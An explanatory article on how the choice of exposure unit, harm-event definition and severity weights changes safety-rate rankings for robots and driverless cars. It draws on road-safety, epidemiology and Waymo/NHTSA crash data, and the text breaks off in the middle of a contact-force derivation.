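# Choosing the unit of exposure for physical agent safety rates

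## What an exposure unit is and why it changes the ranking

A harm rate is the number of harm events divided by the amount of activity in which they could have happened. Road authorities, airlines and epidemiologists use such rates because a count of injuries depends heavily on how much activity there was. Wundersitz and Hutchinson (2008) point out in *Identifying and improving exposure measures* that truck drivers may have more crashes a year than car drivers simply because they drive more. The same problem applies to physical agents, which are robots, vehicles and other machines whose AI system chooses actions that affect the physical world. A warehouse running 500 robots will probably record more injuries than one running five, even if the 500 are a safer model.

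The formula is short:

harm rate = harm events ÷ exposure

A harm event is an occurrence that meets a stated definition of injury or damage, and each one counts once. Exposure is the amount of activity, measured in a chosen unit. For a robot, the unit could be a task (one assignment, from the instruction until the robot finishes, refuses or stops), an action (one command, or a short sequence of commands, that the robot issues during a task), an hour of running, or an hour of running with somebody within reach. For cars, it could also be a mile driven. Older industries haven't settled on a single unit either. Qin, Ivan and Ravishanker (2004), in *Selecting exposure measures in crash rate prediction for two-lane highway segments*, note that commercial aviation divides incidents by flight hours or by take-offs and landings, while the US Coast Guard divides them by the number of workers.

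Wolfe (1982) considered it obvious in *The concept of exposure to the risk of a road traffic accident* that accident rates need a common measure of exposure before they can be compared. Even with a common measure, the ranking of two machines can reverse when an analyst switches both to a different unit, even if neither machine behaves differently.

### Exposure as a number of trials

In 1982 the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer described a unit of exposure as a trial whose result is "the occurrence or non-occurrence of an accident". *Definitions and Concepts*, a US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) chapter on the risks to pedestrians and cyclists, quotes this definition. Risk is then the chance of an accident in one trial. Qin and colleagues give one truck trip and one pedestrian crossing as examples of trials.

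A unit of exposure is like one toss of a coin. *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk* (Elvik, 2014) traces this idea to Siméon Denis Poisson, who studied repeated trials with two possible outcomes, where the probability stays the same and no outcome affects the next. Poisson worked out what happens when the number of trials N is very large and the probability of failure p is very small, as is usual when counting accidents. The expected number of accidents is λ = N × p, and the chance of seeing exactly x of them is λ^x × e^(−λ) ÷ x!. If a robot does 60,000 tasks, each with a 2 in 10,000 chance of a harm event, λ is 12, so we expect 12 harm events.

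A task makes a fairly good trial because it has a start and an end, and it either hurts somebody or doesn't. Smaller events can be better. Elvik would count events that last a few seconds, such as encounters between vehicles, braking and lane changes, and calls the vehicle-kilometre a "black box" because it doesn't show what happened along the way. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for robot arms. The benchmark runs robot-control models in simulated kitchens and on simulated tabletops, and divides safety violations by "triggered events", the moments when a safety rule starts to apply because, say, a grasp begins or the robot lets go of an object. Raw violation counts would depend on how often such moments arise, which differs between models and tasks.

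An hour is a poor trial because it can contain any number of harm events. An analyst can treat it as one by recording only whether at least one harm event occurred, and Hauer's definition, as FHWA explains it, does allow a fixed period of walking to serve as a trial. But a per-hour rate normally counts every event, so it is not a probability.

### Probability per trial and rate per unit of time

Epidemiologists keep these two quantities apart. Cumulative incidence is the share of a group that becomes ill or injured during a set period. Person-time incidence is the number of new cases divided by all the time that the members of the group spent under observation, added together in person-years or person-hours. (The vocabulary can confuse. In epidemiology "exposure" mostly means a suspected cause, such as riding without a helmet, whereas in road safety it means the denominator.)

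A worked example in *Measures of Risk*, part of a textbook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compares a person-time rate with cumulative incidence. Investigators follow 2,100 women for four years, and 16 of them develop heart disease. Many others drop out, so the group contributes 6,400 person-years instead of the full 8,400. The person-time rate is 16 ÷ 6,400, or 2.5 cases per 1,000 person-years. The cumulative incidence is 16 ÷ 2,100, or 7.6 per 1,000 women over the four years, which averages 1.9 a year. The second figure is too low because it treats every woman who left as if she had stayed healthy to the end. The same problem arises in a robot fleet when machines enter service in different months and the operator withdraws some of them early. A rate per robot-hour accounts for these differences in time in service, which the share of robots that ever hurt someone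 does not reflect.

The drawback of a person-time rate is that it has no fixed scale. Martin, in *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time*, points out that 100 people followed for two years give the same denominator as 200 people followed for one, and that the choice of time unit is arbitrary. Twelve events per 1,000 hours is also 0.012 per hour, or about 105 per year of non-stop running, so the rate is not a probability, which cannot exceed 1. CDC also warns that person-time assumes constant risk, so that ten people observed for one year count the same as one person observed for ten years. For robots, that would make 1,000 hours on one worn machine equivalent to one hour on each of 1,000 new ones, which seems unlikely to hold in general.

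Ranking the same people by accident rate and by accident probability can give opposite orders. Elvik takes figures from a 2002 study of drivers aged 26 to 40. Those who drove about 1,270 km a year had 72.4 accidents per million km, about twelve times the rate of 5.8 for those who drove about 25,500 km. Elvik's figures can be converted to a yearly probability by multiplying each rate by the yearly distance and applying Poisson's formula. The low-mileage drivers then have an 8.8% chance of at least one accident in a year, compared with 13.8% for the high-mileage drivers.

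Engineers who certify protective systems use both kinds of measure and choose between them by how often the system has to respond. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that the international standard IEC 61508 sets the dividing line at one demand per year. A system that seldom has to respond can be broken for months without hurting anyone, so engineers measure the probability that it will be in a failed state when a demand comes. A system that responds all the time may cause a hazardous event as soon as it fails, so they measure how often it fails.

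### Robots A and B

In a hypothetical example, two robots each run for 1,000 hours, and every harm event injures a person.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours run | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks per hour | 60 | 12 |
| Actions per task | 20 | 200 |
| Hours with a person within reach | 200 | 600 |
| Harm events | 12 bruises | 5 bruises, 1 fracture |

So A does 60,000 tasks and issues 1.2 million actions, while B does 12,000 tasks and issues 2.4 million actions. A person-present hour is an hour of operation with at least one person within the machine's reach or path. Dividing the same 12 and 6 events by each denominator gives the following rates.

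| Harm rate | Robot A | Robot B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 hours | 12 | 6 | B |
| Per 10,000 tasks | 2 | 5 | A |
| Per million actions | 10 | 2.5 | B |
| Per 1,000 person-present hours | 60 | 10 | B |

A is safer than B only per task. A's manufacturer could therefore advertise the per-task rate and B's manufacturer any of the other three, and every figure would be correct. The table doesn't weight injuries by severity, so a fracture counts the same as a bruise, and with so few events, some of the gap could be chance.

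The rows are tied together by how each robot works:

rate per hour = rate per task × tasks per hour

The hourly rate for A is 2 per 10,000 × 60, or 0.012 per hour, and for B it is 5 per 10,000 × 12, or 0.006 per hour. Similarly, the rate per task is the rate per action times the number of actions per task, and the rate per hour is the rate per person-present hour times the share of hours with a person within reach.

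These conversions also show when the ranking will flip. Dividing A's rate by B's gives a rate ratio of 0.4 per task. A works five times as fast, so the ratio per hour is 0.4 × 5 = 2. If A were only 2.5 times as fast, at 30 tasks an hour, the two hourly rates would be equal. Below that speed, with the same harm per task, A would be safer per hour too. The ranking can flip when robots work in different ways. If A and B worked at the same speed, used the same number of actions per task and spent the same share of their time near people, the ratio would be identical in all four units and the choice of unit would hardly matter.

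The conversion cannot predict how an agent's hourly rate will change if it works faster. If B's owner sped it up to 60 tasks an hour, the formula would give 30 events per 1,000 hours, but only if harm per task stayed the same. Road data give some reason to doubt that it would. On rural two-lane roads in Michigan, Qin and colleagues found that single-vehicle crashes grew in proportion to traffic volume raised to a power of about 0.4. On that curve, doubling the traffic increases crashes by about a third and lowers the crash rate per vehicle by about a third, even though the road is unchanged. They conclude that a simple crash rate is not a proper way to compare sites with different traffic.

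### Reversals outside the example

The effect is not an artefact of the invented numbers. Elvik recounts a 2004 example from Hauer that compares two ways of timing a left-turn signal at a junction, known as leading and lagging. Lagging signals have the lower rate of left-turn accidents per vehicle turning left. The two rates are equal when the denominator is the number of turning vehicles plus oncoming ones. Leading signals have the lower rate when the denominator is the product of the two flows, on the reasoning that a collision needs one vehicle from each. Elvik comments that it is not obvious which of these measures, if any, best reflects the opportunity for an accident.

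In sports medicine, *Limitations of athlete-exposures as a construct for comparisons of injury rates* (Danielsen, Gompers and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of knee-ligament injuries in football in which the same proportion of women and men were injured, but the women's rate per unit of time was twice the men's. The researchers suspect that training partly explains the difference. Injury risk can be up to ten times higher in a match than in practice, and men tend to practice more, which adds a lot of low-risk time to their denominator. This is hard to spot with the field's standard unit, the "athlete-exposure", which counts one athlete in one practice or one match, however long it lasted. A robot-hour can hide the same kind of mixture, because an hour in an empty aisle at night counts the same as an hour in a crowded one at noon.

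### Matching the unit to the question

In Wundersitz and Hutchinson's view, the choice of exposure measure depends on what the data are for. Robots A and B would suit different people.

A buyer with a fixed amount of work should compare injuries per task. To complete 60,000 tasks, A needs 1,000 hours and injures people 12 times, while B needs 5,000 hours and, at its present rate, injures people 30 times. This buyer should prefer A. A manager who will run one robot for a fixed number of hours, however much it gets done, should compare injuries per hour and expect half as many from B.

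A worker stationed next to the machine cares about the risk of injury per hour spent there, however quickly the machine clears its orders. The reasoning behind person-present hours is already in ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery safety, which *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes as its starting point. A hazard, such as a hot surface or a heavy load, becomes a hazardous situation only when a person is exposed to it, and harm may then follow. During an eight-hour shift with someone always within reach, the expected number of injuries is 0.48 with A and 0.08 with B. If injuries occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 38% with A and about 8% with B.

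The engineers who build the control system care instead about how reliable each decision is. A causes one injury per 100,000 actions and B one per 400,000. These rates help engineers find where the software goes wrong, but the buyer can't use them alone, because B takes ten times as many actions to finish a job.

An analyst can publish more than one of these. *Epidemiology of sports-related concussion in seven US high school and collegiate sports* reports both a risk per athlete-season, which is meaningful to parents and coaches, and a rate per athlete-exposure, which is better suited to scientific comparison of the factors behind an injury.

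A denominator that is too close to the danger can hide the effect of safety features. Bjørnskau and Ingebrigtsen (2015) accept that events that could end in an accident are, in theory, the ideal measure of exposure, but they warn that such a measure can "control away" important risk factors. They prefer one that captures taking part in traffic without tracking accidents too closely. Suppose Robot A spends only 200 hours near people because its designers made it wait until an aisle is clear. The waiting keeps people from getting hurt, but dividing by person-present hours removes all credit for it, and A looks six times as dangerous as B. Per hour of running, where the waiting still counts in A's favour, the gap is a factor of two.

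## Deciding which harm events to count

The choice of which harm events to count can also reverse a ranking. The example counted only injuries, which gave robot A 12 harm events and robot B 6. Suppose B had also broken 20 items of stock and A none. Counting breakages would raise B's total to 26, and A would then have the lower rate per hour as well as per task.

Driverless cars provide the best-documented examples of how to choose which harm events to count. US companies must report many driverless-car crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also publishes its crash data and explains what it leaves out.

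### Injuries and property damage

Most road crashes injure nobody. According to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2022*, 4.23 million of the 5.93 million police-reported crashes that year, or 71%, damaged only property. A rate that includes them mainly measures property damage. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that such crashes cost $101 billion in 2019, about 30% of the economic cost of all US crashes. An insurer therefore has good reason to count them, but they should be counted separately from injuries if the question is whether a machine hurts people.

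Waymo's main comparisons use injuries and airbag deployments. An airbag deployment is a useful marker of a hard impact because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting pain, and Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty. The nearest equivalent for a robot might be a contact force above a fixed limit, logged by a sensor whether or not anyone reports pain.

Property damage would mean crushed stock and bent racking for a warehouse robot, and broken glasses and scratched floors for a home robot. If two robots have similar injury rates but very different combined totals of injuries and property damage, the difference comes mostly from property damage.

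### Near misses

US crash reports leave out near misses, which are dangerous situations that cause no injury or damage. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which sets the reporting rules, a crash must involve a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The agency kept that definition when it sought to renew the rules. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that requiring companies to report near misses, or automated interventions that prevented an impact, would add to their workload. The robot benchmark RoboRisk, by contrast, counts near misses as harm.

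If a robot arm stops 10 cm from someone's hand, one engineer could log a near miss and another could log a safety system working correctly. The number of near misses also depends on what distance counts as too close, and on whether the robot's sensors are good enough to detect when someone is that close. A cautious robot that stops often could easily end up with a worse record than a less cautious one.

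Near misses are still useful as a warning, so an operator should record them, but in a separate column from harm events, with the distance and speed that define them. If the operator counts them in the harm rate, the rate will jump when an engineer changes the detection distance, even if the number of injuries stays the same.

### Events the agent didn't cause

Under NHTSA's order, a car is involved in a crash if it hits something, or if its steering or braking contributes, or allegedly contributes, to another vehicle's impact. When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car and those in which the car was in a valid parking space, because police records don't count such vehicles either. It includes all other crashes regardless of fault, which it regards as a legal question.

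In one case, a minibike rider fell off in the next lane, and the riderless bike tumbled into the path of a Waymo car. The collision didn't cause the rider's minor injuries, but Waymo (2025) counts it as an injury crash in its release notes because someone was hurt in a sequence of events that involved its car. Human crash databases use the same criterion.

Counting only the crashes that the agent caused could greatly reduce the total. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, 88 of which were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. The driver behind usually gets the blame for those, so this rule might remove most of the 88 or very few, depending on how often the Waymo car was in front.

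Any such rule has to apply to both sides of the comparison. A US police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles on average. If exactly one driver were to blame for each crash, a fleet as safe as human drivers would appear to have about 44% fewer crashes if it counted only the crashes it caused while the human rate included all crashes.

Insurance claims offer one way to apply a fault rule evenly to human drivers and driverless cars. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* that a third-party liability claim arises only when another party asks for compensation, so for both groups, claims data exclude crashes without attributed liability. Using this measure, a study led by the insurer Swiss Re and cited by Waymo found 76% fewer property-damage claims over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims.

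In a warehouse, someone may back into a stationary robot, or a forklift driver may swerve around a stalled one and hit a rack. Counting only what the robot struck would miss the second case. It seems safer to count every harm event in which the robot played a part, and to publish a second figure for the events it caused, as judged by someone other than the manufacturer. If manufacturers judge their own cases, large differences between companies in the share of events attributed to "human error" are a warning sign.

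If somebody trips over a robot on its charging dock, the operator should either count the fall and include docked hours in the denominator, or leave both out.

### The lowest severity that counts

Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the crashes that Waymo reported changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. The share ranges from 34% in Austin to 43% in San Francisco. These contacts usually leave dents and scratches, and Waymo knows of no reliable figure for how often human drivers have them. If Waymo's crash rate included them and the human rate didn't, the comparison would make its cars look much worse than they are.

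Even for human drivers, the minimum damage that qualifies a crash for a police report varies by state. Blincoe and colleagues list it as $300 in Arizona, $500 in Georgia, $1,000 in California and Texas, and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, while Pennsylvania goes by whether a vehicle needs towing. Among the cities where Waymo operates, a $700 dent would therefore qualify in Phoenix and Atlanta but not in Los Angeles or Austin.

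The minimum can also change over time. Until June 2025, driverless-car companies had to report crashes with any property damage, and Waymo's safety page still describes that rule. Now they generally have to report a damage-only crash if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Otherwise, they have to report it only if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, a company generally doesn't have to report a crash in which a van reverses into its driverless car and does $600 of damage, but it would have to if its car had reversed into the van.

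NHTSA wanted to exclude crashes in which someone else hit a stationary car, which makes sense for finding defects. But no data on human drivers follow such a one-sided rule, and Waymo has stopped comparing its damage-only crashes with those of human drivers. A chart spanning the rule change would probably show the crash rate dropping in mid-June 2025 even if the cars drove exactly as before.

A harm category with a minimum severity should include all harm above that minimum. Waymo reports "serious injury or worse" because a category for serious injuries alone would exclude deaths, and a machine that killed people instead of seriously injuring them would appear to become safer. Injuries of unknown severity also need a rule. Waymo initially excluded them, then reviewed the crash descriptions in 2024 and added four cases from earlier releases in which someone had reported being hurt.

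For robots, the minimum should be an injury that a shift supervisor or a parent can recognise without medical training, such as one that leaves a visible mark or needs first aid. Police reports show the danger of requiring medical judgement. Blincoe and colleagues note that officers grade injuries without medical training and typically without examining the victim, and that the grades vary between states. Above the minimum, severity weights can separate a bruise from a fracture. If the minimum is too vague, neighbouring sites with the same robots will report similar numbers of fractures but very different numbers of bruises.

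### Who reports, and how completely

Human drivers often don't report crashes to the police. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 59.7% of damage-only crashes and 31.9% of injury crashes never reach police records. The records are more complete for worse injuries, missing about 34% of people with minor injuries, 27% of those with moderate ones and 6% of those with serious ones. The researchers assume that the records include virtually everyone with more severe injuries.

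Waymo's page gives the share of damage-only crashes not reported to police as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The federal table has 59.7%, so the higher number looks like a typing error. Correcting for 59.7% means multiplying police-reported damage-only crashes by about 2.5. Using 69.7% would raise the multiplier to 3.3 and make human drivers' rate of these crashes look a third higher.

The percentages are less certain than their decimals suggest. They rest partly on interviews in 2009 and 2010 with about 2,300 households that had recently had a crash. In that survey, 36% of the vehicles with damage but no injured occupants were not reported to the police. The estimate rose to about 60% because insurance records contained far more claims than the survey implied. NHTSA's 1981 telephone survey found that 47% of all crashes went unreported, and its 2010 survey found about 30%.

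This correction increases Waymo's estimated advantage over human drivers. Its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human rate of 3.77, which is adjusted for the missing 32%. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The advantage is large either way, but part of the 82% figure depends on a household survey that is more than 15 years old.

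Driverless fleets report far more completely. Their cars carry cameras and other sensors, and under NHTSA's order a company must act on an alleged crash it hears about from any source, including the news. It has five days to report the worst ones. Even so, NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes than its rivals simply because it hears about more of them. NHTSA also doesn't require companies to report mileage, so its counts are not rates.

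NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not cover robots in homes or warehouses. It binds only the companies it names, and it applies to crashes on publicly accessible roads involving vehicles made primarily for public roads. Workplace or product-safety law may require reports of serious injuries, but a bumped shin or a chipped table will probably go unrecorded unless someone chooses to log it. Home robots will probably have the least complete records. NHTSA notes that manufacturers of privately owned cars with driver-assistance features may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and manufacturers of home robots are in a similar position.

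An unusually low ratio of minor to serious events suggests that some reports are missing. US police records contain about two damage-only crashes for every injury crash, but the ratio rises to 3.3 to one when Blincoe and colleagues add unreported crashes. The right ratio for robots is unknown, but a fleet that reports ten injuries and no breakages is probably missing some reports. If a fleet's rate doubles in the month when the operator fits contact sensors, the increase probably reflects better detection.

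### Crashes, crashed vehicles and injured people

Once an event qualifies, an analyst still has to decide whether to count the collision, the machines in it or the people it hurt. Waymo explains the trap with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have driven 200 miles, with one crash and two crashed vehicles:

crash rate = 1 ÷ 200 miles = 0.5 per 100 miles

crashed-vehicle rate = 2 ÷ 200 miles = 1 per 100 miles

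A driverless fleet of one car also drives 100 miles before colliding with somebody else's car. The fleet records only its own miles, so its rate is 1 crash per 100 miles. It looks twice as dangerous as the human drivers if its rate is compared with their crash rate of 0.5. Comparing it with their crashed-vehicle rate correctly shows that it is exactly as safe as they are, since every driver in the example had one crash in 100 miles.

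National figures for 2022 show how large the error is. The crash and injury counts below come from NHTSA, and the count of crashed vehicles comes from Waymo's page. All the counts are police-reported. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year.

| US roads, 2022 | Count | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 5,930,496 | 1.9 |
| Crashed vehicles | 10,528,849 | 3.3 |
| Injured people | 2,382,771 | 0.75 |

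A fleet that matched the average driver would have 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Compared with the figure of 1.9 crashes per million miles, it would look nearly 80% worse than average. This mistake is common because official summaries tend to list crashes without the number of vehicles involved. Scanlon and colleagues list seven earlier studies that compared automated cars with police data, and six of them used the rate per crash. They work at Waymo, which benefits from the correction, but their arithmetic is right.

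Injured people per mile is a good measure of the total burden on a population, since a crash that hurts four people counts four times. But for a fleet in mixed traffic, this rate falls as the fleet grows. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, injuring two people. If the fleet owns one of the cars, its rate is two injured people per 100 miles. If it owns both, its rate is two per 200 miles, which is half as high even though the cars are no safer. The crashed-vehicle rate is 1 per 100 miles in both cases.

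Dividing the number of injured people by the number of vehicles in the crash removes this bias but adds another. Two injured people would count as two in a single-car crash but as one in a two-car crash. The division is also hard to do in practice because companies give NHTSA only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt.

A warehouse that replaces forklifts with robots could easily make the same mistake. If its old log has one line per collision but the robot supplier counts every robot involved, a collision between two forklifts is recorded once and a collision between two robots is recorded twice. Both methods record one event when a robot hits a person or a shelf. So if the robots look worse than the forklifts only in collisions between machines, the first thing to check is how each log counts those collisions.

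## Weighting harm by severity

So far, robot A's 12 bruises have counted as 12 harm events, and robot B's 5 bruises and 1 fracture as 6. Few people would agree that a fracture is no worse than a bruise. An analyst can allow for the difference by giving each kind of harm event a severity weight, which is the number of reference events (here, bruises) that it counts as:

severity-weighted rate = Σ(weight × events) ÷ exposure

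The analyst multiplies the number of events at each severity level by that level's weight, adds up the results and divides the total by exposure. If a fracture counts as w bruises, A scores 12 and B scores 5 + w per 1,000 hours.

The alternative to weighting is to report a separate rate for each severity level, as Waymo does with its crash data. This avoids having to decide how much worse a fracture is than a bruise, but it doesn't give an overall ranking of A and B, because A has fewer fractures and B has fewer bruises.

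Counting every event equally is still a weighting decision, because it sets w = 1 for every event. *LEASH* (2026), a study of safety in AI-controlled robots, uses one HARM label for both damage and situations that would probably have led to it. An arm about to hit a person gets the same label as an arm that strikes the tabletop. *LEASH* argues that judging how close each run came to damage would be subjective and make the labels inconsistent. A single label seems reasonable for testing whether a safety system steps in, but a harm rate built from these labels could not distinguish a robot that scuffs tables from one that swings at people.

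### The break-even weight

B's score of 5 + w equals A's score of 12 when w = 7, so B is safer per hour if a fracture is less bad than seven bruises, and A is safer if it is worse. People who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree on whether it is above or below seven.

Weighting changes only the numerator, so the analyst still has to choose a unit of exposure, and the break-even weight depends on that choice.

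| Severity-weighted rate | Robot A | Robot B | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 hours | 12 | 5 + w | 7 |
| Per 10,000 tasks | 2 | (5 + w) ÷ 1.2 | None: A is always lower |
| Per million actions | 10 | (5 + w) ÷ 2.4 | 19 |
| Per 1,000 person-present hours | 60 | (5 + w) ÷ 0.6 | 31 |

Somebody who counts a fracture as ten bruises would therefore prefer A per hour and per task, but B per action and per person-present hour. For any two robots and two severity levels, the formula is:

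break-even weight = (A's bruise rate − B's bruise rate) ÷ (B's fracture rate − A's fracture rate)

If the answer is negative, one robot is better at both severity levels, so no weight can change the ranking. This happens when harm is counted per task, because A has fewer bruises and fewer fractures.

### Where weights come from

US highway engineers often convert crashes into "equivalent property-damage-only" crashes by dividing the cost of each kind of crash by the cost of one that hurts nobody. North Carolina's transportation department (NCDOT) puts the cost of a damage-only crash at $15,100 and a fatal crash at $12.9 million in 2024 dollars, so a fatal crash counts as 854 damage-only crashes. A serious-injury crash ($760,000) counts as about 50, a minor-injury crash ($255,000) as about 17, and a possible-injury crash ($149,000) as about 10.

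NCDOT bases these costs on FHWA's *Crash Costs for Highway Safety Analysis*, first released in 2018. FHWA assigns $11.3 million to a fatal crash in 2016 dollars, and about 85% of that is the value of lost quality of life rather than money anyone is billed. Economists base this value on people's willingness to pay to reduce their risk of death, estimated largely from the extra wages they accept for dangerous jobs. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

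Critics object that poorer people can afford to pay less for the same reduction in risk. Robots also raise a problem of consent, because a toddler in a house with a robot hasn't accepted the risk, even in the loose sense that a worker does by taking higher pay for a dangerous job.

The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* counts only economic costs, such as medical bills and lost wages, and not lost quality of life. It gives $2.05 million per death and $6,600 per damaged vehicle in a damage-only crash, so a death counts as much as about 311 damaged vehicles. These costs are per person or vehicle, while NCDOT's are per crash, so an analyst shouldn't mix the two sets.

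European rail regulators use a much simpler measure, "fatalities and weighted serious injuries", in which a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death, a convention fixed by law. A serious injury is one that keeps somebody in hospital for more than 24 hours, and lesser injuries aren't counted. On NCDOT's figures, by comparison, a serious-injury crash counts as only about a seventeenth of a fatal one. The European Union's reference values for passenger safety divide the weighted total by train-kilometres in one version and passenger-kilometres in another, so agreeing on weights hasn't settled the choice of exposure there.

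Trauma researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, mainly by threat to life. A person's overall grade is that of their worst injury. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US truck-safety regulator FMCSA, lists the grades from 0 (no injury) to 6 (maximum), next to the five-level scale that police use. The grades can't be used directly as weights, because a 4 isn't simply twice as bad as a 2. The US Department of Transportation converts them to weights by valuing each as a fraction of a death: 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.047 for a moderate one, 0.105 for a serious one, 0.266 for a severe one and 0.593 for a critical one. A bruise is normally minor and a simple forearm fracture moderate, so w is about 16 (0.047 / 0.003).

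Health economists use disability-adjusted life years, which add the years of life lost through early death to the years lived with a disability, multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). Suppose a broken wrist has a weight of 0.05 and takes 70 days to heal, and a bruise has a weight of 0.01 and lasts 7 days. The broken wrist takes away 3.5 days of healthy life and the bruise 0.07, so w is 50. Early disability weights came from panels of health professionals, and later ones from surveys of the public. Researchers still disagree about whether healthy people can judge what a disability is like, and whether a death at 80 should count for less than a death at 30.

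*First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests AI advice on medical consultations, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. The researchers chose these weights by searching a grid of values for ones that gave stable rankings. Stable rankings are useful in a benchmark, but they don't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

Applied to robots A and B, these systems fall on both sides of the break-even weight of seven.

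| Source of weights | Fracture | Bruise | w | Lower per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| NCDOT, serious and minor | $760,000 | $255,000 | 3 | B |
| National Safety Council, disabling and evident | $174,000 | $45,000 | 4 | B |
| *First, do NOHARM*, moderate and mild | 8 | 1 | 8 | A |
| US Department of Transportation, moderate and minor | 0.047 | 0.003 | 16 | A |
| Life-year example above | 3.5 days | 0.07 days | 50 | A |

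The gap between 3 and 16 is surprising, because both figures are based on US estimates of willingness to pay. Much of the gap probably comes from how injuries are graded. Police officers grade a wide range of injuries as "minor", including some that a doctor would grade higher, and the cost per crash also covers vehicle damage and any other people hurt. The average of $255,000 is therefore far more than a bruise costs. An operator who uses it for bruises caused by robots will overvalue them relative to fractures. Weights based on medical grades are a better starting point for robots.

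Some robot benchmarks now have language models grade severity. *CAPSafe* (2026) averages scores from 1 to 10 given by two models, whose rankings of the hazards had a correlation of 0.94. When human judges compared 30 pairs of hazards, they agreed with the scores on which was worse in 28 of them. These results support the order of the scores but not the distances between them. If an analyst used the scores as weights, the worst hazard could count for at most ten times as much as the mildest.

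*GuardianBench* (2026) scores likelihood and severity on separate scales from 1 to 5, and the severity score assumes the accident has happened. An analyst weighting a log of real injuries needs only the severity score, because those accidents did happen.

### One fracture, many bruises

A high weight makes the index depend on very few events. If events occur independently at a steady rate, the variance of the weighted total is weight² × expected events, summed over the severity levels. Suppose the records of A and B match their long-run averages, and w is 7. Both score 12, but A's variance is 12 and B's is 5 + 49 = 54, so their standard deviations are 3.5 and 7.3. The fracture, one of B's six events, accounts for 91% of B's variance.

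With w at 16, B would average 21 per 1,000 hours and be clearly worse than A. But B averages only one fracture per 1,000 hours, so it has a 37% chance of having none in a given 1,000 hours. It would then score about 5 and probably look safer than A. It also has a 26% chance of having two or more fractures, which would raise its score to about 37 or higher. Small counts of severe events make any harm rate less reliable, but weighting multiplies their effect on the total.

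One remedy is to merge the top severity levels so that a chance death moves a ranking less. NCDOT also lists a single cost of $4.1 million for fatal and serious-injury crashes combined, equal to 273 damage-only crashes. This figure implies that about 28% of the combined crashes were fatal. A light robot arm may break wrists but almost never kill anyone, so the merged weight would include deaths it is unlikely to cause. For a driverless forklift, the merged weight might be too low.

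The index can also improve when deaths increase, if enough minor events are prevented. Using NCDOT's costs, an operator whose new software prevented 900 damage-only crashes and caused one extra fatal crash would report an improvement. Giving deaths more weight only increases the number of damage-only crashes that must be prevented to offset one.

### Grading contacts that injured nobody

Many contacts between robots and people cause no visible injury. An operator can grade these contacts by comparing the force a sensor records with the limits that robot safety standards set for each body region. A single force limit would treat a push on the palm the same as an equally forceful blow to the temple.

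ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, lists maximum forces and pressures for 29 places on the body, based mainly on the onset of pain. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, incorporated these limits in 2025. The standard now requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures where robots may touch people, although the limits themselves are in an advisory annex.

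Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, measured pain thresholds in 112 working-age adults. They squeezed each spot on the body slowly or struck it with a pendulum at increasing speeds until the person felt slight pain. For a blunt impact, they propose limits of 90 newtons on the temple, 200 on the thigh and 330 on the palm. Dividing the measured force by the limit gives a severity score, so an impact of 180 newtons scores 0.55 on the palm and 2 on the temple. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, subtract the same ratio from 1 to get a safety margin, which is negative when the force exceeds the limit.

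At a grade of 1, about three-quarters of people would already feel slight pain, because Behrens and colleagues set their limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds. Early studies suggest that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the pain limit. An operator could therefore sort contacts into those below 1, those from 1 to 3 and those above 3, and have someone check for injury after any contact in the top group. Contacts that injured nobody belong with the near misses unless the operator's definition of harm includes pain.

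Where there is no sensor at the point of contact, the operator can estimate the force from the robot's speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the standard's method by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. When the spring is most compressed, the energy stored in it, F² ÷ 2k, equals the kinetic energy given up, ½μv². The peak force is therefore

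F = v × √(kμ), where μ = (robot mass × body mass) ÷ (robot mass + body mass)

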